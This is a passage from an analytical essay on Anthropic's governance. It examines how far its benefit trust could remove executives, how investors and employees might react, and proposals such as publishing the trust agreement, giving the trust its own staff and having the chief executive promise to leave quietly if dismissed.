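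Amazon and Google own non-voting shares in Anthropic and sell it computing power. They know from the prospectus that the trust chooses most of the directors, so they could hardly claim surprise at instructions from a new chief executive. They would probably care more about who could pay for the roughly $800 billion of computing that Anthropic has agreed to buy. Google could also gain from hiring Anthropic's researchers. Public shareholders have even less say, though they could sue.

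Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would give the directors some protection in such a suit. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gave the example of Twitter. Its directors might have thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run the company, but he offered so much money that refusing would have breached their duty to shareholders. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, can weigh the public's interest against the price, so they would have a lawful reason to dismiss an executive who was making shareholders rich if they could show what the danger was.

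The trust's appointments give mixed evidence on how this would go. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, so a bank or a judge would be slow to dismiss him as a crank. Hastings has built a large technology company, so staff might believe that the business could survive under a board he supported. But two of the four trustees joined in 2026, the trust left a board seat empty for more than four months, and Cuéllar was a trustee for less than nine. An engineer who noticed this could conclude that the trustees weren't preparing for a fight. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that it's hard to find qualified people who own no AI shares and have no ties to a competitor. Loops supposes that a conflict of interest was also the reason Kreps left.

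Outsiders do not know whether the trustees have ever threatened to remove a director, or whether they have a candidate to replace Amodei. It is also unclear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a decision. A dispute over a release might therefore begin with an argument about who had the authority to decide.

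### Making an order easier to follow

The easiest proposal to carry out is to publish the trust agreement and the voting agreement, as loops has urged. Publication would raise confidence in the trust if the override proved hard to use, and lower it if the override proved easy. Either result would be better for employees than guessing. Secrecy probably already reduces support for the trust, because a company with a reassuring agreement has an obvious reason to publish it, so people may suspect the worst of one that stays hidden. *Strategic Ambiguity in Global Games* suggests that vagueness can also discourage support by itself.

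Loops suggested that the share sale might make the documents public. But attaching them to a prospectus of several hundred pages would not make them common knowledge, because few engineers would read them, and those who did would not know whether their colleagues had. A one-page summary that Dario Amodei presented to the whole staff would do far more to create common knowledge. It would need to state the required majority, whose votes count towards it, and the steps by which the trust's directors could replace him.

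Giving the trust its own staff would mainly solve a different problem, which is that trustees with other careers may not know what to ask the company for. They can already request any information or resources they reasonably need, though Morley and colleagues mention exceptions for customers' secrets and clearly unreasonable expense. Two or three experienced researchers working for the trust could read safety tests, talk to worried employees and tell the trustees when a reassuring answer was incomplete. This would also help with compliance, because the trust's directors could then give detailed reasons on the first day, which OpenAI's board failed to do. For that to work, the researchers should not depend on Anthropic's managers for their pay or their next job.

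Filling empty seats promptly would also help with votes, because a group of four directors can outvote the other three, but with one of its seats empty it might only tie. Employees are also more likely to take an order seriously if it comes from people they know by name. The trustees could meet the staff every few months and report on what they had asked the company to change. Seeing managers carry out even small requests would give employees better evidence of the trustees' authority than a legal document does.

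The November share sale suggests that investors can tolerate a trust with a good deal of power. On the 17th, when the cover of the prospectus described the trust's right to elect most of the directors, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it priced 980 million at $83, so a clear description of the trust's power did not stop investors from buying. They may have trusted the founders' votes to keep the trustees in check, though, in which case a stronger trust would have made the shares less attractive to them.

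A public promise by Amodei might do more than any of these measures. He could tell the staff that if the trust's directors ever dismiss him, he will leave quietly, ask the other founders not to seek an override, and urge everyone to keep working for his successor. He might break the promise, but employees who remembered it would have less reason to assume that their colleagues were about to follow him out. When Altman told an audience in June 2023 that his board could fire him, he did not say what he would do if it did.
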